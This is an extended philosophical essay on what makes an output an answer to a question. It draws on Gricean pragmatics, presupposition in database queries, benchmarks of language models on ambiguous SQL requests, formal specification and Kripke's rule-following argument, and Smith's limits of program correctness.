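The philosopher David Braun rejects this approach. He holds that to answer a question is to provide information about its subject, so the reply that Hong Oak Yun is over three inches tall answers "Who is Hong Oak Yun?", even though it would be useless to nearly everyone who asks. On this view, context affects how helpful an answer is but not whether it is an answer. Braun may be right about the English word "answer". But an asker who would reject that reply has excluded it from the set of answers she intends, and a system designed to serve her must take her reasons into account, so the contextual theories are more relevant here.

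### Grice and the question under discussion

If a teacher is asked which of Ann, Ben and Cal passed and replies "Ann", most listeners conclude that Ben and Cal failed. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences in lectures in 1967. In his account, cooperative speakers give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, stay relevant, and speak clearly. He called these rules maxims. The teacher knows the results, and if Ben had passed, mentioning him would have been relevant and more informative, so the listener infers that he failed. The same reasoning applies to Cal. Grice called a conclusion reached this way an implicature. Taken strictly, the teacher's answer is compatible with four possible worlds, because Ben and Cal could each have passed or failed, and the implicature narrows these to one.

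The answer "Ann" can imply that nobody else qualifies, but a speaker can cancel this implicature without contradiction by adding "and I haven't marked the others yet". The inference also depends on the speaker being informed and cooperative. A program that prints "Ann" because the office has entered only her mark gives no such warning. The closed-world assumption lets a database draw the same conclusion, but by rule, whether or not the records are complete.

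"Be relevant" is the hardest of the maxims to make exact. Groenendijk and Stokhof suggest that relevance depends on the topic of a conversation, and that this topic is a question, spoken or implicit. The linguist Craige Roberts turned this into a theory in 1996, in which participants keep a stack of questions under discussion. A remark is relevant if it at least partly answers the question on top, and a new question is relevant if answering it helps answer the one beneath it. "Did Ann pass?" is therefore relevant when the participants are trying to find out who passed, and "no" also partly answers that larger question.

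Systems that answer questions about databases need something like this stack. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on conversations in which a second request depends on an earlier one. A user who has asked for the 2023 sales of Product A may then ask, "What about Product B?" Only the previous question makes it clear that the user wants Product B's sales for 2023.

### A "none" that misleads

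The exam took place in all eight worlds. If we add a ninth world, in which the university cancelled it, a query for students who passed returns an empty list there, just as it does in the world where all three failed. In the ninth world, someone who takes "none" to mean that all three failed has been misled, although every record in the database may be correct.

Philosophers say that her question presupposes that an exam took place. In Belnap and Steel's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when the statement is true. "There was no exam" therefore corrects the question rather than answering it. A simple partition can't represent this difference, because it would give the ninth world, where the exam was cancelled, its own cell, as if the cancellation were another exam result.

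Jerrold Kaplan dealt with the problem in the late 1970s in a database system called CO-OP. In his best-known example, a user asks which students failed a certain course in a certain term, when nobody taught the course that term. "None" is literally correct, but it suggests that the course ran and everyone passed. CO-OP broke the query down into the sets it mentioned and the links between them. The system checked these parts, such as whether the course had run that term, and reported the part that was empty. It ran the checks only when the whole query returned nothing, so they added little work.

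Kaplan's method works because the form of a query shows some of what the asker takes for granted. Someone who asks which students failed a course normally assumes that the course took place. But the method finds only presuppositions that the database can test. If the database lists the course but the lecturer never handed in the marks, CO-OP finds that the course ran, and the answer "none" is as misleading as before.

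### Ambiguous questions to databases

Huo and colleagues list in detail what database queries leave out, and distinguish six kinds of ambiguity in what the user wants. They made clear requests vague, so that a model has to get clarification from a simulated user before it can write the right SQL.

| Kind | Example | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | "Show bills" | invoices or legislation |
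| Syntactic | "Get orders for customers from 2020" | whether the orders or the customers date from 2020 |
| Semantic | "Recent transactions" | how recent |
| Schema linking | "List users by status" | account status or login status |
| Query intent | "Show the top customers" | by revenue or by number of orders |
| Knowledge linking | "Get Impact Score" | which defined score the user means |

Seven more kinds arise even when the user's aim is clear. They concern rounding, duplicates, sorting, tied ranks, blank values, division by zero, and whether customers without orders belong on a list of customers and their orders. A user may never have thought about these, but the SQL has to handle each one somehow.

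The models of 2025 were poor at finding out what they needed to know. When GPT-5 had to follow a fixed conversational format, it solved the opening request in 14.5% of tasks, the lowest score of the seven models. Its score rose significantly when Huo and colleagues gave it the clarifying conversations that two other models had held with the user. GPT-5 could write the queries, so much of its difficulty was working out what to ask the user.

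Because Huo and colleagues introduced the ambiguities themselves, they knew the intended resolution of each one. In *ARCS*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead left six existing databases unaltered, had a language model propose questions about them, and selected 101 that were realistic and ambiguous. One is "Report the total revenue for each nation in 1995". Revenue may be before or after discounts, and may include or exclude returned items. The nation may be the customer's or the supplier's. The year may apply to any of four dates, from the order to the receipt of the goods. These choices give 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 readings, each with its own SQL query.

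Hu and colleagues did the annotation themselves, spending about two and a half hours on each question. When they went through the questions a second time, they found errors in over 60%, including ambiguities and readings that they had missed. They were still writing their guidelines during the first round, which probably accounts for some of the errors, since the earliest questions had the most. But they were specialists looking for ambiguity with the database open in front of them, and an ordinary person asking a question will probably notice far less. A final check found errors in under 2% of the questions, but it used the same people and the same guidelines, so it can't rule out readings that none of them considered.

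The most recent model tested, GPT-6 Sol, produced the right result in 75% of tasks when it was given the intended reading of every ambiguous phrase, and in 52% when it had to find the ambiguities and ask about them. GPT-5 did better on the full task, with 58%, although its list of ambiguities was never exactly right. It found all the real ambiguities more often than any other model, but it also listed some that weren't real. An unnecessary question takes the user only a moment to answer, while a missed ambiguity can change the result without the user noticing.

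### Can the context go into the query?

A defender of the specification view will say that all of this belongs in the query. Instead of "Who passed?", the asker should write "Which of Ann, Ben and Cal passed the June exam? List all of them, and say so if there was no exam." This wording removes every ambiguity in the example so far. Hu and colleagues do the same on a larger scale by giving every model a short list of conventions, such as leaving numbers unrounded and returning all the objects that tie for first place. Huo and colleagues list rounding and ties as ambiguities, but neither counts as one once the instructions include these conventions.

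But the words in each addition also need interpreting. "The June exam" doesn't specify the year, and "pass" may or may not cover a student who failed at first and won an appeal. One of the conventions in *ARCS* lets the model include "additional relevant columns" that the question mentions, so the model still has to judge what is relevant. Another is to return names where they exist, but an office with two students called Ann Lee can't tell them apart by name.

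Huo and colleagues build such chains into their tasks. A user asks which items "need urgent care" and, when the model asks what that means, replies that it should rank them by a score called AVS. Huo and colleagues removed the definition of AVS from the documentation, so the model has to ask again. This shows that a clarification can need clarifying, but not how often that happens, because the gap is deliberate. Their chains end in SQL, where "elderly people", for example, becomes the condition `age > 80`. That settles the threshold, but as with Ann's missing phone number, someone must still decide what to do with people whose age is blank.

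In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) added context to everyday questions, such as whether coffee is good for you, which depends on your blood pressure and whether you are pregnant. They had language models write follow-up questions with a choice of answers, and attached these to the original question. People and models comparing two responses then agreed with one another 3 to 10 percentage points more often, and in some cases the preferred model changed. Human reviewers judged the lists of choices complete only 75% of the time. One list, for a question about pumpkin pie, offers 3–6 servings, 8–10, or 12 and more, which omits seven. Without added context, the models' responses suited Western, wealthier and younger users better than others.

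In the example of the three students, once everyone agrees on the eight worlds, there are 4,140 ways to partition them. Each partition is a question that a formula can state, and the asker could in principle number the questions and send only the number. So a query can include all of a question's context, provided that the possible worlds are fixed. None of these questions can express the possibility that there was no exam, because the eight worlds exclude it. Someone has to think of that ninth world before a formula can mention it, and the same is true of a tenth, in which Ann's appeal is still pending.

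In practice, the additions can stop when the remaining possibilities make no difference to which answers the asker would accept. If Ann has passed, for example, Ben's appeal doesn't matter to the tutor. This guarantee is weaker than proponents of the specification view hoped for, but it is often enough, and databases make it easier to achieve. Hu and colleagues point out that "New York" could mean a city or a state, but is not ambiguous if the database records only cities. Even then, the database determines only which answers are available, so an asker who meant the state still gets the city.

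The context view has a difficulty that is clearest in work on "why" questions. Suppose Art is a vegan and is allergic to chocolate. He ate fruit rather than ice cream because he is a vegan, but he ate fruit rather than chocolate because of his allergy. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen therefore included in the question both the alternatives and a relation, set by the context, that determines which facts are relevant. Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that, without limits on this relation, the theory "allows just about anything to count as the answer". Saying that context fixes any output's meaning likewise explains nothing if "context" means whatever makes that output the right one.

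Van Rooij's version avoids this objection because it specifies which part of the context fixes the meaning, namely the asker's decision and what she stands to gain. But two people in the same room, with the same database and the same conversation behind them, can differ in these respects. The interface that Hu and colleagues propose reflects this by listing the readings that the question and the database allow and having the user click on the one she meant.

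## The view that the asker's intention fixes what an answer means

When a user clicks on one of 32 readings of "total revenue", she adds information that was in neither the question nor the database. On the intention view, that information is what she meant, and the answer had to match it from the start. Her question was an attempt to express it, and the formula is usually someone else's attempt, so either can be wrong.

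Lahiri bases his case for formal specifications on this idea. He argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, so every specification is a guess until the user confirms it. *Testing Specifications In Dafny* (2024) likewise concludes that nobody can prove a specification correct, and that engineers can only test it and trust it more as it passes.

Lahiri distinguishes this task from translating a complete text, such as the statement of a theorem, into logic. Someone translating a theorem can aim to be faithful to its words. A request like "remove duplicates" is incomplete, so its specification has to include things that the user meant but didn't write.

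### From a single test to a whole language

Lahiri orders specifications by how much of a program's behavior they determine. Suppose a user wants a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The weakest specification she can give is a test, for example that [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] should give [2,3]. This determines the result for only that pair of lists.

A code contract is a condition that the computer evaluates whenever the program runs, like the Python assertions about duplicates. It applies to every input the program receives, but it catches a wrong result only when one occurs, and it can contain only conditions the computer can execute. A logical contract can also quantify over infinitely many values ("for every x"), and a verifier has to prove in advance that the program satisfies it for all inputs.

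Domain-specific languages are at the far end of the range. Each is a notation for one kind of task, and a specification written in it is complete enough for software to generate the program. The 3DGen system uses language models to translate the prose standards for network messages into such a notation, and a verified compiler then produces the code that reads the messages. It has done this for 20 standard formats, including DNS, which computers use to look up internet addresses.

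A specification further along this range fixes more of the program's behaviour, but it isn't more likely to be what the user meant. A test that she has approved is right for the case it covers, while a misunderstanding in a complete specification ends up in the code. Lahiri recommends using the levels together, for instance by checking a postcondition against tests. This helps because a user who can't read a quantified formula can still tell whether [2,3] is what she wanted.

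### "Only if" and "if and only if"

Experts can misread these formulas too. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, examined a program for common elements from a collection of basic programming problems. Another research group had moved the problems to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. GPT-4 had written both the program and its specification, and the verifier had confirmed that they matched. The specification had two conditions, one of which ruled out repeats in the result. The other was:

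```
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
```

The arrow `==>` means "only if", so a number may be in the result only if it is in both a and b. For the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the right result is [4,5]. The condition excludes [6], because 6 is in only one list, but it allows [4], [5] and the empty list. The first assertion about duplicates also allows the empty list, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass verification.

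The group that made the collection had reviewed the specifications by hand and given this one its top label, "strong". Lahiri found the gap by having software substitute wrong results and check whether the specification rejected them. Replacing the arrow with `<==>`, "if and only if", fixes the specification by requiring that a number be in the result exactly when both lists contain it. The specification then rejects [4], [5] and the empty list, but still allows [5,4], which Lahiri considers acceptable.

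He found two more specifications labeled "strong" that were too loose. One, for removing the elements of one list from another, had the same one-way arrow. The other, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that no difference exceed the result, so for the list [1,4] it would accept 1,000 as well as 3. The reviewers may have missed these gaps because they already knew what each program was for, and "everything in the result is shared" is easy to read as a description of the shared elements.

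The collection's tests also contained mistakes. One gave the cube of 5 as 25 because someone had miscopied 125. Although the test was the official standard, anyone would blame it rather than a program that returned 125. The intention view explains this well, since nobody had meant 25.

The corrected "if and only if" condition still doesn't determine whether the output may repeat a shared value. If the lists are [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], both [2] and [2,2] satisfy it, and only the separate ban on repeats excludes [2,2]. Nothing in the request for shared elements supports that ban. TiCoder, an interactive system that Lahiri helped to develop, looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user about them. In Lahiri's example, the user rejects [2,2], which shows that she wants each shared value once. If she had approved it, a specification that banned repeats would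 have been too strict.

### A specification that the asker can read

Users can judge a test without training, but a test covers little of a task. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, want the user to judge a specification of the whole task instead. They work with Ansible, a language for configuring computers remotely, and represent the user's intention as the set of all programs that would do what she wants. Only she knows which programs belong in this set, but she can't read Ansible, so she has to read the specification that the verifier will use. Councilman and colleagues consider this requirement inherent in the problem, whatever the design.

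They decided against tests because correctness would then depend on how good the tests were, and even a simple test can mislead. For example, someone might run `import numpy` in Python to check whether the numpy package is installed, but the command also succeeds if the current folder contains a file called numpy.py.

Their formal query language consists of short commands, each with a verb, a description of the thing to act on, and details such as locations. The request to copy a file from /path/a to /path/b shows what it has to make explicit. An Ansible user works from one machine, the controller, and configures others. She might want a copy within the remote machine, from the controller to the remote machine, or in the opposite direction. All six language models that Councilman and colleagues tried copied the file from the controller, although the request meant a copy within the remote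 machine. In the formal language, a query for moving a file labels both locations:

```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

The language also leaves out details that only an expert could check. On Debian, a version of Linux, the numpy package is named python3-numpy, and a user who didn't know this could approve a query containing the wrong name. The query therefore contains only "numpy", and a knowledge base supplies the name for each system. This makes the query easier to read but moves part of its denotation into the knowledge base, where the user won't see it. The knowledge base held only one value where several were right, such as a single location for the program zsh, so the verifier rejected 39 correct programs.

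The six models wrote 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, and the verifier accepted 83% of the correct programs and rejected 92% of the incorrect ones. Councilman and colleagues wrote the formal queries themselves, so the experiment tested the verifier but not whether users would recognise their own intentions in such queries.

One of the tasks was to copy a file within the remote machine. None of the 60 programs did this correctly, but the verifier accepted 49 of them. A program that copies from the controller will produce the right file if the controller has one with the same contents, and the verifier lists this condition in its output as an assumption, not an error. The full system that Councilman and colleagues envisage would ask the user to confirm such assumptions, but the experiment omitted that step.

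Seven other incorrect programs passed because of a one-way "if". The queries required the program to create a file if it was missing, or restart a machine if it needed restarting, but the programs overwrote the file or restarted the machine every time. A person reading such a query will usually assume "and otherwise leave it alone", but the formula didn't include that, just as the formula for common elements lacked its second direction.

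*FlowCheck* (2026) applies a similar idea to web apps that people create by describing them to a language model. Its specification language is less expressive than those of other verification tools so that non-programmers can inspect it. The language describes actions, elements and flows of information that the user can see, and the app's interface displays the specification. Both projects limit what an asker can specify so that she is more likely to understand what she approves.

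### Plus and quus

Asking the user to confirm a specification makes sense only if she has a definite intention to compare it with. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument that nothing about a person determines what she means, even when she uses a plus sign.

Suppose she has only ever added numbers below 57 and now wants to know what 68 + 57 is. She expects 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer is 5, because what she has always meant by "+" is a different function, quaddition, or "quus" for short. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's definition:

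x ⊕ y = x + y if both x and y are less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5 otherwise

The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of the two numbers and grants that her memory is perfect. He asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant the sum. Her past answers can't be that fact, since all of them are correct for both functions. As Kripke writes, in a passage Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples".

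A test suite has the same limitation. A program for quaddition passes a test of all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. Adding a test for 68 + 57 excludes this program but not one that departs from addition at a larger number. A postcondition such as `result == x + y` usefully covers all numbers at once, but it contains "+", and the sceptic's question was what the asker means by that sign. If she explains it as counting two heaps together, he can ask whether "count" has always meant what she thinks, because she has only counted small heaps.

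A computer's behaviour doesn't determine what its answers mean either, just as the circuit's behaviour didn't determine whether it computed "and" or "or". In *Kripke contra computationalism*, Feser (2012) notes that if an adding machine starts to print 5 for larger numbers, whether it is malfunctioning depends on which program it is running.

Sensible functions can agree on every case so far, just as addition and quaddition do. A program that returns each shared element once and a program that keeps repeats give the same results for all lists without repeats. A user who has only thought about such lists has given no sign of which program she wants. Kripke himself called the sceptic's proposal wild, and no real asker wants quaddition, but a user could realistically want either of these programs.

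The argument gives no reason to prefer another view of meaning because, as the philosopher Paul Boghossian noted, it works against anything with content, mental or not. For example, people have applied SQL's rules for blanks to only finitely many queries, so a sceptic could ask what those rules require for the next one.

### Would, should and "worse by a disjunction"

An obvious reply is that the asker would have said 125 if asked. On this account, a person's dispositions determine what she means. Defining the intended set as what the asker *would* accept relies on the same idea.

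The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains why many philosophers find it inadequate to say that an asker's dispositions fix what she means. Some numbers are so long that she would die before taking them in, so she has no disposition to give their sum. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass is disposed to break when struck on Alpha Centauri, even though no glass will ever get there. Boghossian replied that the glass could break there without being a different sort of thing. But an asker might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers, and what she would say with such a brain doesn't show what her actual dispositions are.

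For specifications, mistakes are the more serious difficulty. Someone who always forgets to carry is disposed to answer that 19 + 19 is 28. If her dispositions fix what she means, 28 is correct by her standard. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 to count only what she would say in normal conditions, when she is clear-headed and nothing interferes with her thinking. But a person who meant some other function, and kept getting it wrong, could give the same answers in those conditions. Excluding that person seems to require first saying what she means, which is what the dispositions were supposed to explain. Kripke also objected that meaning concerns what a person should say, not what she is disposed to say.

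The dispositional reply may well be good enough for inputs that an asker could examine, but it still doesn't distinguish her mistakes from her unusual wishes. If she approves a test that gives the cube of 5 as 25, she has probably made a mistake, but we can't tell that from her approval alone.

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis looked for the missing fact outside the asker. He held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that things that share them are really alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* contrasts being electrically charged with being electrically charged and not part of a fish. Quaddition likewise combines two procedures, one for small numbers and one for the rest, so in Lewis's words "quadding is worse by a disjunction". Someone who has given no thought to large numbers therefore intends to add, because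 addition is the more natural of the functions that fit her behaviour. To intend to quadd, she would have to say or think something that favoured it.

This is close to how programmers read a request, since they count a special case only if someone mentions it. It also leaves room for the special cases that specifications need, such as returning −1 when a search finds nothing. But Lewis's account doesn't settle which of the two readings of "remove duplicates" is meant, because neither is clearly more natural. Boghossian also doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Lewis's account raises a further problem for Lahiri, who makes the user the final authority on what she means because she normally knows this better than anyone else. If objective naturalness helps to determine what she means, it's unclear why she should.

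Kripke's solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, gives up the search for a fact about the speaker. Other people may say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases and her mistakes aren't bizarre. Talking this way is useful because it tells a shopper which grocers will count out five apples as she would. But a community has also added only finitely many numbers, so the sceptic can ask what the community means. Its usage is also a poor guide to what an asker means when she wants something uncommon. Even if most programmers kept one copy of each duplicate, the user who wanted [1,3,4] would be right about her own request. Kripke concluded from the communal account that there can be no private language. Wright (1984), who admired his discussion, argued that this conclusion does not follow in the way Kripke describes.

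Other philosophers deny that meaning needs an explanation in more basic terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes later work in which Wright proposed that a person's own best judgement about what she intends determines what she intends. Of these accounts, this one fits Lahiri's argument best because it explains why the user has the last word. But it only works if she has made a judgement about what she intends, and askers often haven't.

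### Askers who have not decided

*Specifications Don't Exist*, by the verification company Galois, reports that the company's clients regularly haven't thought about whether a specification should allow some behaviour until an engineer asks. They have plenty of documents, from two slides to 7,000 pages of requirements, but these are incomplete and inconsistent. When an engineer reports that the system does something its specification seems to exclude, the client may reply that it doesn't matter, or that they changed it six months ago.

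Galois concludes that there is reason to think nobody can write a precise and coherent specification of most software as a whole, including web browsers and word processors. The problem arises even for PDF, a document format with a well-maintained standard and many programs that read it. When a PDF won't open, people tend to blame the program reading it, so every such program tries to repair files that break the standard, and each repairs them slightly differently. In a large collection of files, Galois could identify some as good and some as bad, but most were neither. Galois worked for several years with the body that maintains the standard to produce a formal specification, but the result neither matches what existing programs do nor expresses what Galois thinks they should do.

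The network formats that 3DGen handles show that some formats can be specified. Galois itself lists parsers, programs that read structured data, among the systems that suit formal specification, along with compilers and cryptographic libraries. It suggests that useful specifications tend to be those that designers and users broadly agree on. They don't agree about damaged PDFs, and with so many people involved, Brian Cantwell Smith's question of whose intention counts also arises. Several years of failure on one format are good evidence that asking the users wouldn't produce a specification, though they don't prove that one is impossible. Partial specifications are still possible. For instance, the compiler for the Rust language guarantees that programs in its safe part won't cause memory errors, whatever else their users want.

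A defender of the intention view can reply that an asker doesn't need a complete intention in advance if she can judge cases as they come up. The user who rejected [2,2] may never have thought about repeats before TiCoder showed her that test. TiCoder also lets her answer "undefined" instead of yes or no when she has no view. A specification then has to match her intention only in the cases she has decided, and any choice is acceptable in the others until she decides them. Galois also favours test cases as partial specifications, because they are useful immediately and don't require developers to describe the whole system.

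But the user may have decided what she meant by "shared elements" only when she saw [2,2], rather than discovering what she had already meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher George Wilson holds that what we mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time". If the user decided on the spot, her intention can't have made yesterday's output of [2,2] wrong, because she had no intention about repeats yesterday. Someone who believes that intentions fix the meaning of answers should probably accept this and say that yesterday's answer was neither right nor wrong on that point. This makes little practical difference, since asking her is the right step either way.

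Judging cases one at a time is also difficult because the cases are connected. Galois's engineer warns the client that allowing one behaviour means allowing another, which the client hasn't considered either. An asker can approve two results even though no rule she would accept could produce both, and she must then give one up. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (2026) describes a planned experiment in which users provide and refine test cases while a language model writes the code, to measure how well the tests express what the users want. The users will work on assigned problems, so the experiment should show more about how people state requirements than about how they arrive at them.

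The user could judge [2,2] because she could see everything relevant. If the output is a customer number, she can't judge it without knowing which customer it belongs to, and her intention, however clear, doesn't connect the number to that person.

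## The view that a system's connection to the world fixes what an answer means

On October 5, 1960, an American radar station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat didn't believe the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader was in New York. The radar had picked up a reflection from the rising moon, which the designers hadn't foreseen.

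Everyone at that meeting knew what they were asking, and the report was a clear answer. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) uses the false alarm to argue that proving a program correct can't guarantee that it will do what people intend, because no proof covers the relation between the program's model of the world and the world. The world-connection view starts from that relation. For example, a customer number stands for a certain person because a shop issued it to her.

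### Programs, models and the moon

According to Smith, a designer first forms a model, a simplified picture of the relevant part of the world, and then writes the program in terms of that model. The model behind a traffic light, for example, assumes that vehicles contain a certain amount of metal and take a certain time to cross. But bicycles contain too little iron to trigger the detectors under the road, and Smith once saw the lights change when a slow tractor was only halfway across. Every model has to leave things out, but the program still has to act in the real world, where those things can affect the result.

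Smith points out that model theory, a branch of logic, relates descriptions and programs to models, as when an interpretation pairs a formula with the numbers that satisfy it. Despite its name, it does not explain how models correspond to the world, and he wrote in 1985 that nobody had a theory of that correspondence. One reason he gives is that logicians developed their methods largely for mathematics, where abstract structures are themselves the subject.

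A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, and the designer writes both in terms of the same model. Smith imagines a program that must split a number C into two factors, with the specification A × B = C. A program that always returns 1 and C meets this specification, so for 14 the user gets 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. If the designer adds that neither factor may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Smith wanted computer scientists to call such proofs "relative consistency" rather than "correctness", since they show only that two descriptions agree.

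The factoring specification is too loose, and its author can repair it once she sees the output. The false alarm caused by the moon exposed a different fault. A warning program could satisfy its specification if both were built on the assumption that only missiles produce such echoes. A simulation wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because it uses the same model. In another false alarm that Smith describes, an operator mistakenly loaded a training tape of a full-scale Soviet attack onto a computer that then took over from the main one, and people briefly took the recorded attack for a real one. The data may have described an attack accurately, but they came from a tape rather than from radar.

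Smith also asks whose intention a correct system should fulfil. In his example, the public wants peace. The President thinks this requires a strong defence, and the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. The weapons designers request a system to monitor radar signals, the computer companies agree to respond to six radar patterns, and the engineers build amplifiers with certain characteristics. A technician then writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on one wire.

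Smith leaves the question open, and it may have no answer for the system as a whole. A single output is easier to judge. The people at the meeting needed to know about missiles, so the output had to answer their question, whatever the technician intended. Four volts indicated missiles only as long as every link between the sky and the wire held, and at moonrise the radar pattern appeared without any missiles.

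### What survives of Smith's argument

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, replied that Smith had claimed too much. Some models, like the tenth-scale aircraft that engineers put in a wind tunnel, are separate objects that share only some properties with the original. But a count of five oranges in a bowl is exactly right about how many there are, even though it omits their colour and taste. Similarly, omitting where the pockets are doesn't make "my jacket is red" any less true.

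Ladkin also adapted an argument that the philosopher George Berkeley had used against John Locke. On a common reading of Locke, we perceive only ideas of objects. Berkeley objected that we could not then tell whether the ideas resembled the objects. Similarly, designers who knew the world only through models could never find out whether a model was any good. They sometimes do find out, so they must have some access to what is being modeled, and can therefore sometimes describe it directly in the specification.

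Counting oranges may allow this, but it doesn't rescue proofs about missiles. Suppose the specification is directly about the world and requires the system to report an attack exactly when missiles are approaching. The program receives only echoes, so a verifier can prove at most that it reports an attack exactly when the echoes have a certain pattern. To reach the specification, the proof needs a further premise:

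the radar receives the pattern ↔ missiles are approaching

Like Reiter's formula about the airline's flights, this premise is a claim about the world, and the moon made it false.

Ladkin accepts something close to this. He lists the warning system among the cases where nobody may be able to establish precisely that the system does what its users intend. His examples of complete success are mostly mathematical, such as a program that computes the greatest common divisor of small whole numbers. The hardware can still fail, so he would weaken the specification to "either the hardware has failed or the result is right". If a system meets this weaker specification but gives a wrong result, its owner knows to call a hardware engineer rather than the programmers.

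The logician Jon Barwise took a similar position on James Fetzer's claim that no proof can establish how a physical computer will behave. Three of Fetzer's critics had replied that the gap between a physical AND gate and the mathematical function is too small to matter. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), Barwise saw this dispute as an instance of an old puzzle about how mathematics can apply to anything physical. A theorem about a model applies to the world to the extent that the model fits it, and people usually learn how well it fits from experience. He thought both sides tended to forget that a model is distinct from what it models, a mistake he called the "Fallacy of Identification".

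Barwise thought models of computers were better than most other models, so he was optimistic about proving programs correct. He was more worried about whole systems, particularly in fields like air traffic control. Proving that a system will do its job also requires modelling its surroundings and its users, including what a user believes about the program and whether she can handle a mouse accurately. He considered this much harder than modelling the solar system.

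Smith's argument therefore holds in a weaker form. People can prove things about the world, but only from premises about the world that the proof doesn't test. Ladkin's greatest common divisor example looks like an exception, because an unforeseen physical event like the moonrise can't make premises about arithmetic false.

### The same steps, different numbers

But a computer that calculates a greatest common divisor receives numerals, and someone has to connect these with numbers. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, discusses an example by the philosopher Michael Rescorla, which uses this program in the language Scheme:

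```
(define (gcd a b)
  (if (= b 0)
      a
      (gcd b (remainder a b))))
```

The program divides a by b, then divides b by the remainder, and continues until the remainder is 0. The last divisor is the answer. For 115 and 20 the remainders are 15, 5 and 0, so it returns 5.

A machine that works in exactly the same way could exist among people who count in base 13. For them, "115" means 1 × 169 + 1 × 13 + 5 = 187, and "20" means 2 × 13 = 26. The remainders for these two numbers are 5, 1 and 0, so their greatest common divisor is 1. The machine still prints "5", which is correct in base 10 but wrong in base 13. Rescorla concludes that only the machine among the base-10 users executes the program for greatest common divisors, although both machines perform the same operations on the same symbols.

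Rapaport, who credits the idea to his colleague Stuart Shapiro, answers that the base can be part of the machine. Common Lisp, a close relative of Scheme, has separate settings for the base in which it reads numerals and the base in which it prints them. With both set to 13, the same code gives the base-13 users their "1". This is a good way to build the machine, but it changes the example, because the two machines now differ internally. The setting must also match the user's habits. If someone who counts in tens types "115" and "20" into a machine set to 13, she gets "1", which looks plausible but is the answer for two other numbers.

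Rescorla gives a simpler example, a machine that doubles a row of strokes. If n strokes stand for the number n, the machine computes 2n. Some textbooks let n + 1 strokes stand for n, so that one stroke represents zero, and under that convention the same machine computes 2n + 1. If the convention applies to the input but not the output, it computes 2n + 2.

The outputs in these examples are all about numbers, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor, following a suggestion by Georges Rey, imagined two computers that go through identical internal steps while one simulates the Six-Day War of 1967 and the other plays chess. The same string might report the loss of a knight in the chess game and the loss of a tank battalion in the war. A proof about the steps of either program would apply equally to the other. Rapaport mentions a real method for analysing x-ray images of crystals that, with a few modifications,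 also solves Sudoku puzzles. He also tells a story about the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who overheard some chemists discussing a molecular structure and thought they were talking about lattice theory, a branch of mathematics. De Bruijn gave them the solution in terms of lattices, and they understood it as chemistry.

Rapaport argued against Turner that a program needs no purpose. He distinguishes which program is running from what it accomplishes. The symbols and rules determine which program is running, but there are as many answers to what it accomplishes as there are interpretations of the symbols. Someone asking a question usually cares about what the program accomplishes. If she wants to know about a war, a chess computer's output can inform her only if the pieces correspond to real armies, and someone has to establish that correspondence when entering the data.

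### Which function does a circuit compute?

Some philosophers hope to identify at least the function a machine computes without mentioning what its states represent. One obstacle is that the same circuit can compute "and" or "or", depending on which voltage stands for "true". Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, show that the problem extends to arithmetic. A device that adds 2 and 3 to get 5 also multiplies 4 by 8 to get 32 if its users let each state x stand for 2 to the power x. A slide rule, for example, adds lengths, and its printed scale lets the user read the result as a product.

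The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini doesn't see such cases as a problem, because relabelling a circuit's states doesn't change how it works. Oron Shagrir devised a circuit that is harder to dismiss. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2024) describes a version in which each input and the output can be low, medium or high. Anyone treating it as an ordinary two-valued circuit, with low as 0 and high as 1, must decide whether medium counts as 0 or 1.

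| Inputs | Output | If medium counts as 1 | If medium counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| medium, medium | medium | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| medium, high | medium | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The circuit computes "or" if medium counts as 1 and "and" if it counts as 0. Shagrir holds that the circuit implements both functions but typically computes only one, and that what its states represent determines which. Piccinini thinks the circuit's immediate surroundings are enough to determine this. In an animal, the immediate surroundings extend no further than the sense receptors and muscle fibres. He also assumes that a system usually performs the most demanding task it can, which here would be the three-valued task.

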